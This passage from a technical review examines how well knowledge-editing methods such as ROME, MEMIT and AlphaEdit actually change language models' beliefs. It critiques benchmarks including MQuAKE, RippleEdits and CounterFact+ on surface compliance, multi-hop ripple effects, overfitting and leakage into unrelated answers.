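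A bigger problem is that "True" is always the right answer in this test. A model that always said "True" would get a perfect score, and one that tended to say "False" would seem to have rejected the edits. EMMET's result with Qwen on MQuAKE looks suspicious for this reason. The model gave the new answer only 38.2% of the time but called it true 74.1% of the time, while no other editor scored above 16.8% on the judgment. Also asking whether the old statement is true ("The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French") would show whether the model can tell the two apart. Liu and colleagues criticize the field for testing edits without negative examples, but their own true/false test also lacks them.

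### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Multiple choice avoids this problem by putting the old and new answers side by side. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues edited 1,000 zsRE facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then asked it to choose between its original answer and the new one for each question. In some runs they added a third option for expressing uncertainty. The new answers here are true and replace the model's mistakes. For example, the model had placed Superman in a fictional universe called New Gods, and the edit corrected this to the DC Universe.

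Gu and colleagues use the term surface compliance for cases in which a model generates the new answer but doesn't choose it over the old one. The table compares free generation with the two-option test (percent):

| Model | Generates the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |

With RLEdit, the model generated the new answer for 72.5% of the facts but chose it for only 41.9%, so at least 30.6% of the facts show surface compliance. For UltraEdit, the minimum is 21.2%. AlphaEdit has no such gap overall, but individual facts may still differ. On these figures, surface compliance is a serious problem for two of the three editors, although Gu and colleagues call it pervasive.

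Comparing probabilities would have missed this. Gu and colleagues also measured how far the new answer's log-probability was ahead of the original answer's when the model received the question without options:

$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = \log P_{\theta'}(y_e \mid x_e) - \log P_{\theta'}(f_\theta(x_e) \mid x_e)$$

Here $x_e$ is the question, $y_e$ is the new answer, $f_\theta(x_e)$ is the unedited model's answer and $\theta'$ denotes the edited weights. The average for RLEdit was 8.17. With natural logarithms, this means the new answer was typically thousands of times more probable than the old one, but the edited model chose the old one more often when given both.

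The difference might be explained by which layers the editors change. AlphaEdit changed layers 4 to 8, while RLEdit and UltraEdit changed matrices in layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. After a change in an early layer, more of the model can still use the new information, whereas a late change may mostly affect which words the model outputs. But the editors also compute their updates differently, and the study didn't vary the layers separately.

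Gu and colleagues' results are good evidence that the model can handle multiple-choice questions, although the paper doesn't present them that way. When a passage supporting the new answer came before the question, the unedited model chose that answer 88.5% of the time. The models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit did so about as often, at 89.1% and 88.9%, so the edits didn't destroy the ability to handle this format. Finding an answer in a passage is easier than recalling it, but AlphaEdit's score of 79.4% shows that a model can also pass the test from memory.

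The format affects the scores. Averaged across three versions of the instructions, the unedited model chose the new answer 38.4% of the time when the old one came first and 40.7% when the new one came first, so the order of the options made little difference. When Gu and colleagues added the uncertain option, these averages rose to 51.3% and 50.0%, which is odd because an extra option should take choices away from the other two. These increases of 12.9 and 9.3 points came from the format alone, and both are larger than the gains over the unedited model from RLEdit (8.2 points) and UltraEdit (3.6 points). AlphaEdit's gain of 45.7 points is much too large for the format to explain.

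### Passages that support one answer

The supporting passages are part of a larger test of how edited models respond to text placed before the question. Gu and colleagues prepared four kinds of passage for each fact. For the question of who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, for example, the model's original answer was "Aubert" and the new answer was John Russell Hind.

- A passage for the old answer, written by the unedited model itself. Gu and colleagues kept it only if the model repeated the same answer after reading it.
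- A passage for the new answer, written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2.
- An irrelevant passage, such as a description of a country house in Scotland.
- A passage for a third answer that is neither old nor new, in this case the astronomer Karl Ludwig Harding.

Another model checked that each passage did or didn't support its answer, as intended, and it was right in 98 of 100 hand-checked samples. Even so, some of the beliefs the edits had to replace were very weak. For example, the unedited model's passage about the asteroid 14 Irene describes it as a radioactive isotope.

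Here is how often each model then chose the new answer over the old one (percent):

| Passage | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| For old answer | 14.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| For new answer | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Irrelevant | 17.6 | 69.4 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| For third answer | 31.5 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

A passage supporting the old answer lowered AlphaEdit's score from 79.4% to 5.9%. But the unedited model was affected nearly as much, keeping its own answers only 11.5% of the time when given a passage supporting the new answer. Following the passage may also be the right behavior, because the instructions told the model to use the given information as well as its own knowledge. These results are therefore only weak evidence that edited facts are much more fragile than facts learned in training.

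The irrelevant passages are a fairer test because they give the model no reason to change its answer. With them, AlphaEdit lost 10 points, and the unedited model lost 16, moving further toward its original answers. The passages for a third answer are harder to interpret because neither option matches what the model has just read. AlphaEdit's 53.6% there is close to chance.

The paper's text doesn't always agree with this table. It describes models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit as choosing the new answer less often than the unedited model, both with no passage and with irrelevant passages, but in the table they choose it slightly more often. It also describes the gain from a passage supporting the new answer as larger for every editor than for the unedited model. In the table, the unedited model gains the most, at 54.8 points, and AlphaEdit gains only 14.1.

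Part of the confusion may come from which facts each analysis covers. The caption of the figure on passages refers to facts that showed surface compliance, while the appendix refers to facts for which the model chose the new answer but didn't generate it. With no passage, the edited models would score 0% on one group and 100% on the other by definition, so the table presumably covers all 1,000 facts. Both the text and the table show the large difference between AlphaEdit and the other two editors.

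### Editing the same facts again

Facts change more than once, so an editor should also be able to replace a previous edit. Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts three times. The first round installed the true answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third put the true answers back. With no passage, the models chose the latest target at these rates (percent):

| Editor | First round | Second round | Third round |
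|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

The low scores in the second round are hard to interpret because there is no baseline for them. The unedited model chose the true answers 33.7% of the time, but it may have recognized some of them, so it would probably choose the false answers less often.

The third round is easier to compare with the first because the targets are the same. No editor returned to its first-round score, and RLEdit fell below the unedited model. Gu and colleagues conclude that conflicting edits leave residues that make the model's memory harder to restore. That is plausible, but by the third round each model had received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and the number of edits alone could have lowered the scores. This explanation seems less likely for AlphaEdit, because Suresh and Hariharan found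 its ordinary scores stable up to 3,000 edits. A cleaner experiment would make 2,000 edits to unrelated facts between the first and third rounds.

The loss also occurred in only some conditions. Between the first and third rounds, AlphaEdit's score rose from 5.9% to 13.5% after a passage supporting the old answer, and from 53.6% to 60.8% after a passage supporting a third answer. It fell from 69.4% to 64.6% after irrelevant passages.

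### What brings the old answer back

If the old answer survives an edit, some part of the model must still be able to produce it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, tried to find out which part. They use the term "superficial editing" for edits that work on ordinary prompts but fail when certain text is placed before the prompt. In their example, the edited model names Donald Trump as President of the United States, but names Joe Biden again when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" is placed before the prompt.

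The tests used three kinds of opening text: a question like this one, a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, and the old answer repeated several times. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact facts, AlphaEdit had 100% efficacy on the plain prompts, yet the model gave the old answer on 72.5% of the prompts that followed a Wikipedia summary. The figure was 55.0% for ROME and 52.8% for MEMIT.

Xie and colleagues kept a test case only if it had already made a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND return to the old answer, so these figures are not general failure rates. Because they didn't use AlphaEdit to select cases, its high figure does suggest that the same openings tend to cause failures with different editors. It doesn't measure how often users would come across such an opening.

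To find where the old answer comes from, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model once on the plain prompt and once with the opening text. They copied hidden states from the run with the opening into the plain run, one layer and one token at a time, and checked how the answer changed. They also used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from the middle of the model into word probabilities as if it were the final output.

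The opening text weakened the new answer and, separately, restored the old one. The weakening happened at the last token of the subject's name, roughly in layers 5 to 15 of Llama. The old answer still ranked below the new one there, so these layers didn't restore it. It took the lead much later, at the last token of the prompt, where a few attention layers near the end of the model raised its probability and MLP layers tended to lower it.

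Each attention layer contains many heads that work independently. Xie and colleagues switched off the heads whose output most strongly favored the old answer. For Llama edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The largest effect was for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with MEMIT, where the new answer's probability rose from 12.2% to 26.1%. But the old answer remained more probable on average in all six combinations of model and editor tested, including those with a 14-billion-parameter model, so these heads explain only part of the reversal.

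They then looked inside the heads. The output $z$ of a head is a matrix multiplied by an input vector $x$, and singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions:

$$z = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \sigma_i v_i^T x$$

Each $u_i$ is a fixed direction, and the input determines how strongly it contributes. After Llama was edited with ROME, the most influential 10% of directions in one of its last-layer heads were enough to put the old answer among the top five words in 73.5% of cases, while the new answer appeared there in 1.5%. Removing these directions from the selected heads lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 48.6%.

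Xie and colleagues interpret this as original knowledge that the edit left in the attention heads. A simpler explanation is that the heads copy the old answer from the opening text, which names or describes it. A head that copies words from earlier in a prompt would look much the same in these measurements. To separate the explanations, one could put a wrong answer before a question about an unedited fact and see whether the same heads push the model toward that answer.

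A second experiment gives their interpretation some support. Xie and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to stop giving information about certain subjects, then searched for strings of text, not necessarily containing the answer, that made it answer again. Removing the top 10% of directions in the relevant heads lowered the answer's average probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. But this experiment had only 50 samples and tested unlearning rather than editing. CHED provides better evidence that old knowledge remains, because a word merely related to the old answer made MEMIT's edits fail more often.

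### Low confidence and outright denial

A model may also accept the new answer only weakly. Hasegawa and colleagues checked this by comparing the probability that models gave their answers with how often the answers were right. They sorted the answers into bins $b$ by probability and calculated

$$\text{MCS} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big(\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\big)$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in the bin, $N$ is the total, and conf and acc are the bin's average probability and accuracy. A negative score means that the model is underconfident. In tests on ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, ROME and IKE usually made the score on paraphrased prompts more negative. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that this happens because an edit succeeds as soon as the new answer is more probable than any other, so editors have little reason to raise it further. Versions of the models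 with further training on human preferences, which tends to cause overconfidence, ended up closer to neutral. Low confidence in a right answer isn't disbelief, but it probably makes the answer easier to dislodge.

In the most extreme cases, the model gives the new answer and then rejects it in the same reply. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) calls this epistemic dissonance. Its test counts a reply only if the model states the new answer as true, then explicitly denies it and never returns to it. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) gives an example with Qwen3, after an edit that made Swedish the official language of Japan. The model was asked for the official language of the country where the author of *Naruto* is a citizen. Reasoning step by step, it recalled the edit and then wrote that "in reality, the official language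 of Japan is Japanese".

The model is right about Japan. A false edit conflicts with much else that a model has learned, and step-by-step reasoning gives that other knowledge more chances to come up. Most real corrections would cause less conflict, so datasets of false edits are probably a harsher test of whether a model accepts a new answer. But conflict with false edits can't explain the results for RLEdit and UltraEdit, because the answers those models generated and then failed to choose were true.

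## Whether the model draws the consequences of an edited fact

A model that takes a new fact to be true should also change its answers to questions that depend on it. Suppose an editor changes Britain's prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the example that Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) use in *MQuAKE*. A tester could then ask these questions:

| Question | Answer before the edit | Answer after the edit |
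|---|---|---|
| Who is the wife of the United Kingdom's prime minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |
| Who heads the government of the country where Big Ben stands? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Which country's government does Rishi Sunak head? | None | The United Kingdom |
| Who is the prime minister of Britain? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| What is the capital of the United Kingdom? | London | London |
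| Who is Boris Johnson's wife? | Carrie Johnson | Carrie Johnson |

The questions about the prime minister's wife and about Big Ben each take two steps, so researchers call them multi-hop. To name the wife, the model needs the edited fact and then a fact about Sunak. The Big Ben question doesn't name the United Kingdom, so the model has to identify the country before it can use the edited fact.

Locate-then-edit methods are unlikely to answer the reversed question correctly, which starts from Sunak and asks for the country, because they attach the new value to the key for the United Kingdom, and a question about Sunak produces a different key. Meng and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they introduced ROME.

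### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Cohen and colleagues call these further changes ripple effects. They built a benchmark, RippleEdits, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It has 2,000 edits that insert recent facts, 1,000 that replace randomly chosen facts with false ones and 1,000 that do the same for facts about popular subjects. For each of 54 relations, they wrote rules by hand to identify which other facts depend on it. For instance, changing who someone's mother is also changes who their siblings and aunts are. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average.

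They counted a question only if the edit itself had worked and the model had known the relevant answer beforehand. The model could write up to 20 tokens, and it passed if the right answer appeared anywhere in them. Both rules favor the editors, but the scores for GPT-2 XL were still low (percent, averaged over the three groups of edits):

| What the questions test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
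| Facts that follow by a logical rule | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Two steps, edited fact first | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Two steps, edited fact last | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts about the same subject | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The bottom row is the most surprising, because those answers should have stayed the same. The model gave them correctly before the edit and got more than 60% of them wrong afterward. ROME did well with the same model on CounterFact's specificity test, which misses this damage because it covers only other subjects.

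*ChainEdit* (2025) calls facts that follow by a logical rule the hardest kind of ripple effect. The results here for ROME and MEMIT fit that claim, but those for MEND, which did best on such facts, do not. Performance also depends on the subject of the edit. With GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on these questions for randomly chosen facts but only 5.5% for popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more related facts to update.

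Aliases were much easier, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting, although ROME often failed on other names in Yan and colleagues' test. Some of the difference is probably due to the filter in RippleEdits, which leaves out any alias that the model didn't already connect with the fact.

When an edit failed to carry over to related facts, the model usually stopped giving its old answer. Cohen and colleagues read 200 such failures from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA edited with ROME. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45% (with words such as "unknown") and wrote something wrong or unrelated in the rest. So the edit had disturbed most of these facts without correcting them.

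To build MQuAKE, Zhong and colleagues took chains of two to four linked facts from Wikidata and dropped every chain containing a fact that GPT-J couldn't recall. They then used ChatGPT to write three versions of a question about each chain. One part of the dataset uses false edits, and the main experiments use 3,000 items from this part. The other part has 1,868 items based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. A model passes an item if it answers any of the three versions correctly.

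The table shows GPT-J's results, in percent, when it was edited for one item at a time. "Steps" means that the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The unedited model's scores are for the original answers.

| Model | False edits: recalled | Multi-hop | Multi-hop, steps | Real changes: recalled | Multi-hop | Multi-hop, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | 34.3 | 46.8 |
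| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 99.0 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

The fair comparison for ROME's 7.4% is the 40.5% of items that GPT-J answered correctly before any edit, rather than ROME's 88.3%. GPT-J was already bad at these questions, even though it could recall every fact in every chain. The drop from 40.5% is still large. Vicuna-7B, a newer model at the time, fell from 30.2% to 6.9% with ROME.

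With step-by-step prompts, MEMIT's score fell from 11.8% to 5.4% when the model received the edits for all 3,000 items at once. Results from this setting need careful interpretation, because the edits for one item can contradict facts that another item relies on. Zhong and colleagues corrected the dataset for such conflicts in September 2024.

Papers from 2026 still report the problem. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes models that can name a new prime minister but not the party the prime minister leads. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) finds that multi-hop accuracy is much lower than edit success, which is high, in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B-chat, and that the gap is wider in smaller models. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's scores rose as model size increased from 345 million to 20 billion parameters. Larger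 models may therefore do better, but these models are all small by current standards.

### Edits that the question doesn't reach

A transformer runs through its layers in a fixed order, so it can use an edited fact only if it identifies the fact's subject before it reaches the edited layer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which country the world's tallest building is in. The model has to identify the Burj Khalifa and then recall its country. If an edit in layer 5 moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, but the model doesn't identify the building until layer 10, it has already passed the edit and can't use it. The paper calls this "hopping too late".

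Token position adds to the difficulty. ROME computes its key at the last token of "Burj Khalifa", but the question doesn't contain those words. Even if the model has identified the building by layer 5, it has done so at another token, where the key may be quite different.

He and colleagues tested the effect of depth by using ROME on different layers of GPT-J. They took 240 two-step questions from MQuAKE that need the edited fact first and 359 that need it last. The prompt encouraged the model to answer directly, without writing out any steps. "Alone" in the table means a reworded question about the edited fact by itself (percent correct):

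| Edited layers | Needed first: alone | Needed first: two-step | Needed last: alone | Needed last: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

The best evidence for the account comes from single-layer edits to facts needed last. Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 made the fact much harder for the model to recall on its own, yet the model answered more of the two-step questions, about 36 instead of 14. These numbers are small, but it is hard to explain why a weaker edit would do better unless its position mattered. The results for facts needed first are weaker evidence, because the later edit also did worse when the model only had to recall the fact.

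The bottom row shows the remedy that He and colleagues propose, which writes the same fact into six layers. Averaged over both kinds of question, it raised two-step accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. The whole gain came from questions where the edited fact is needed last, and accuracy fell on those where it is needed first. When the edited fact comes last, its new object is also the answer to the two-step question, so a model that had become inclined to say "Spain" whenever asked for a country would pass.

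Leakage is a real possibility, because specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3% with one edited layer to 17.0% with six, and the model's text became much more repetitive. Asking where the second-tallest building stands would help to separate reasoning from leakage. The objection is weaker for the comparison between single layers, since specificity was still 65.6% when the edit was in layer 20.

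### Edits that answer every question about the subject

An edited model can also wrongly repeat the new answer when asked a question that builds on the edited fact. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) edit a model to name Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft. Asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, the edited model answers "Steve Jobs". They call this editing overfit and attribute it to the editing methods' focus on producing the new answer after one sentence.

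GPT-J was tested on two-step questions to which the new object could not be the answer. The model gave that object an average probability of 0.27% before editing, 41.03% after ROME and 25.80% after MEMIT. ROME also raised the probability of the correct answer from 5.20% to 17.96%, so the edit had some of the intended effect. But the correct answer was now more probable than the new object in only 34.9% of cases, compared with 94.2% before editing.

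Their benchmark, EVOKE, separates two things that could trigger the new answer. Some questions keep the subject and change the relation, such as when Microsoft was founded. Others keep the relation and change the subject, such as who founded Amazon. The table shows the average probability that GPT-J gave the edited object, which is wrong in both cases (percent):

| Model | Same subject, other relation | Other subject, same relation |
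|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning | 37.5 | 56.46 |
| MEND | 12.09 | 13.33 |
| ROME | 54.15 | 2.51 |
| MEMIT | 33.45 | 0.95 |

With ROME and MEMIT, the trigger is clearly the subject. We would expect this from ROME's formula, which gives any question about Microsoft much the same push toward "Steve Jobs". This probably also explains why edits in RippleEdits spoiled so many other facts about the same subject. CounterFact's specificity test resembles the right-hand column, where these two editors do well.

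Zhang and colleagues found that adding paraphrases of the edited fact to MEMIT's training signal made the overfitting worse on every test, while adding other facts about the same subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, reduced it. Their method, Learn the Inference, also makes the edited model's internal states and predictions resemble those of an unedited model that has the new fact in its prompt. With ROME on GPT-J, this cut the edited object's probability on two-step questions from 41.03% to 11.12%.

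Removing most of the overfitting did not make the correct answer more probable, however. Its probability fell from 17.96% to 17.17%, and it also fell slightly with MEMIT and on GPT-2 XL. Zhang and colleagues describe overfitting as suppressing the correct answer. If that were the main problem, the correct answer should have become noticeably more probable. It seems more likely that overfitting determines which wrong answer the model gives, while something else keeps it from finding the right one.

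Both accounts can apply to the same edit. A question about the prime minister's wife names the United Kingdom and so triggers the edit, and the model may wrongly answer "Rishi Sunak". The Big Ben question doesn't name the country, so the edit may have no effect on the answer.

### Models that reason before they answer

If a model works out the intermediate step too late to use it, writing that step out should help. Once "Burj Khalifa" is in the text, the model only has to answer a one-step question about the edited fact. The MQuAKE scores partly support this. Step-by-step prompts raised ROME's accuracy on false edits from 7.4% to 19.9%, while the unedited model's accuracy on them did not improve.

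On real changes, MEND reached 38.2%, not far below the unedited model's 46.8%. But ROME reached only 11.3%, though the model it edited could recall every new fact when asked for it alone. Overfitting might explain this, since it could also spoil the intermediate steps, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test that.

Results on GPT-J are a poor guide to models trained to reason at length. The reasoning in these models can also lead them to reject an edit, as when the Qwen3 model recalled its edit about Japan's official language and then rejected it. *CRANE* (2026) studies models that take images and text as input and reason before answering. It finds that existing editors fail on these models in three ways, and that teacher-forced accuracy and exact match can't detect the failures because neither metric evaluates the reasoning.

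An edited model can reach the correct final answer through reasoning that gets a step wrong or never uses the edit. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced a stricter measure that accepts a multi-hop answer only if every intermediate answer is also right. *CRANE* has a language model read the whole chain of reasoning and scores the chain on four measures, one of which concerns whether the edited model used the intermediate entity.

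*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of models, applying AlphaEdit to 13 with 1 to 123 billion parameters, including two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o organized facts from biology, physics, history and economics into hierarchies, and the tests include reversed and multi-hop questions. Luo and colleagues conclude that edits tend to change related facts that should have stayed the same, especially when the edited fact is high in the hierarchy.

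An edit can have this effect and also the seemingly opposite one that RippleEdits and MQuAKE found, because its reach depends on which inputs produce similar keys, and these need not be the inputs for which the new fact has consequences. The benchmark questions in *KnowledgeSmith* are multiple-choice with four options, so a right answer doesn't show whether a reasoning model reasoned from the edit. Luo and colleagues also examined the models' behavior on open-ended questions, from which they identified six main ways in which updated models fail.

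In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead train models to reason over edited facts that a search step retrieves for each question. Their method may avoid both problems, but it no longer relies on the weights to store the fact.

### What should follow from one changed sentence

The right answers discussed so far come from the benchmarks, but Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that there is often no settled right answer. Philosophers have studied for decades how a rational person should revise beliefs given new information, and they have no agreed theory for deciding which old beliefs to give up.

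One of their examples is learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which doesn't determine whether both are American, Canadian, or from somewhere else. Many ordinary edits have this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the model has to replace the address, and no replacement is clearly best.

Other consequences are only probable. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, that should change how likely it is to be venomous, but even experts could disagree about how much. The right change also depends on what else the model believes, which editing benchmarks seldom check. An edit also has no source. A person who read that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so, and might reasonably refuse to believe it. By the same reasoning, the Qwen3 model's return to Japanese is not obviously a fault.

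Hase and colleagues also built a small artificial world in which the right answer is calculable. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people and things from Wikidata, with some properties depending on others. A person's occupation, for example, depends on where they studied. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on this text and compared it with an ideal Bayesian reasoner that had the same evidence. For a person $s$, the reasoner calculates the probability of an occupation $o_d$ as

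$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

where $r_d$ is the occupation relation, $r_u$ is the education relation and $o_u$ runs over the possible schools. For each school, it multiplies the probability that the person went there by the share of its former students who have that occupation, then adds up the results. With invented numbers, suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that someone studied at a school where 60% of students become politicians, and 5% likely that she studied at one where 2% do. The probability that she is a politician is then 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 57%.

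The editor was a rank-one form of LoRA. In one case, it changed Grace Stone Coates's school, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new school but didn't change the occupation. Across all the cases where a dependent answer should have changed, the model got the edited fact right 100% of the time and the dependent fact right 1% of the time. Answers about other subjects hardly changed.

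The 1% is weaker evidence against editing than it looks. The model had memorized over 90% of the facts in its training text, but Hase and colleagues don't show that it had learned to infer anyone's occupation from their school. If it hadn't, no editing method could have made it draw the inference. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Giving the unedited model a new person's school and asking for that person's occupation would test whether it had learned the inference.

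The standard is also debatable. The formula leaves out what the training text says directly about this woman's occupation, which is correct in a world where occupations depend only on schools. But someone who had read many times that she was a Hollywood producer, and then learned that she had studied elsewhere, would reasonably still believe she was one. By that ordinary standard, the edited model was right to keep its answer.

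Some of the scores in RippleEdits have the same weakness. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Cohen and colleagues' rule that siblings have the same mother would give Prince a new mother, but they also use Prince's mother as an example of a fact the edit should leave unchanged. The edit doesn't determine whether Prince's mother changes, Carminowe's does, or neither does because they are half-brothers. In MQuAKE, one false edit makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and another moves the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The model must then say that the employer of the film's creator has its headquarters in Beijing. This follows only if everything else about Watt stays the same, including that he worked for the university two centuries before the film.

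Unclear targets can't explain the results for real changes, though. When the prime minister changes, the name of the prime minister's wife follows from the edit and a fact about the new prime minister, and the capital stays the same. On such questions, the model edited with ROME scored 0.3%, or 11.3% with reasoning, while the unedited model scored 34.3% and 46.8% with the old facts, so the failure is mostly the editor's. The same is true of the other facts about a subject that edits spoiled in RippleEdits, at least where those facts are unrelated to the change. The target would be unclear for a question about who now runs the Treasury, because a new prime minister may or may not appoint a new chancellor.

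## What edits change elsewhere in the model

ROME edits caused models to get many other facts about the edited subjects wrong. CounterFact's specificity test did not detect this because it contains only prompts about other subjects. Under the fourth premise, a good score on that test is evidence that nothing else in the model has changed, including its ability to do arithmetic, write code and refuse harmful requests.

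### When the edited subject is already in the text

An edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's language to English should barely affect a question about Montesquieu's language, because that question produces a key unlike hers. But if the user has already mentioned Darrieux, the edit applies in full at her name, and attention can carry "English" forward to the question about Montesquieu.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, built a version of CounterFact that tests for this. Their dataset, CounterFact+, puts a statement of the edit before each neighborhood prompt: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The scoring rule is the same as CounterFact's. Here are the specificity scores after single edits (percent):

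| Model | Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J | None | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also lose 20 to 26 points, because the word "English" just before the question makes "English" a more likely answer. The prompt alone could therefore explain almost half of ROME's 46-point loss on GPT-J. The rest is leakage that the original test missed. Constrained fine-tuning leaks least on CounterFact+, but this may only mean that its edits are weak, since they carried over to fewer than half of the paraphrases in Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL.

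CounterFact+ is a little artificial because people seldom state the edited fact before asking about something else. But merely mentioning the edited subject can also change an unrelated answer. After ROME was used to edit a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre before "Obama was born in" made the model answer "Rome". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call such edits "loud facts". They give this example as an illustration, not a measured rate, which a tester could find by naming the subject before each neighborhood prompt without giving the new answer.

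The Louvre edit also made "Vatican" more likely, which a test that compares only "Paris" with "Rome" can't detect. The study therefore also compares the whole distribution over next words before the edit, $P$, with the one after it, $P^*$:

$$\text{NKL} = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

Both distributions come from the same prompt, so the added sentence's effect on an unedited model cancels out. On GPT-J, the divergence was about eleven times higher on CounterFact+ than on CounterFact for MEMIT, five times higher for ROME and 1.6 times higher for constrained fine-tuning. These increases are the study's best evidence that the edits themselves cause much of the leakage.

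The absolute values seem too small. ROME's reported divergence on CounterFact+ is 0.000018, which would allow the average probability of any word to change by only about 0.3 percentage points. But on the same prompts, ROME shifted the gap between the true and the new answer by 23 points. The published values may be averages over the vocabulary instead of sums, in which case the ratios between them still hold.

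### How far one edit can reach

In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing*, Gu and colleagues derive a limit on how much an edit can change the output for an input $z$ that it should leave alone. For an update $\Delta W = UV^T$,

$$\|\Delta W z\| \le \|U\|\,\|V^T z\|$$

For a single ROME edit, both sides equal the length of the residual times the share $|g(z)|$. The limit is useful because it separates the size of an edit from its reach. But it is an upper limit, so it can't establish that an edit does harm. Gu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their analysis, that interference is unavoidable.

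Gu and colleagues also tried to protect particular knowledge directly, by penalizing ROME for any overlap between the edit and the activations for five randomly chosen entities. As they strengthened the penalty, the search for the edit took longer. Above a strength of 0.05, it had not finished after 1,000 steps, while 25 are normally enough. They argue that editing and protection inherently conflict, because the two are compatible only if the protected keys point in the same direction as the edited key, which almost never happens in a space with thousands of dimensions.

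The geometry suggests the opposite, because keys that point in different directions are easy to treat differently. An editor can subtract from the edited key whatever it shares with the five protected keys and make the update respond only to what remains. The full change then applies to the edited subject without affecting the five protected entities. Protection becomes hard when the protected keys are so numerous and varied that nothing remains after the subtraction, as they would be if the editor had to protect all ordinary text. The search is probably slow because of this particular penalty and how ROME's optimizer handles it.

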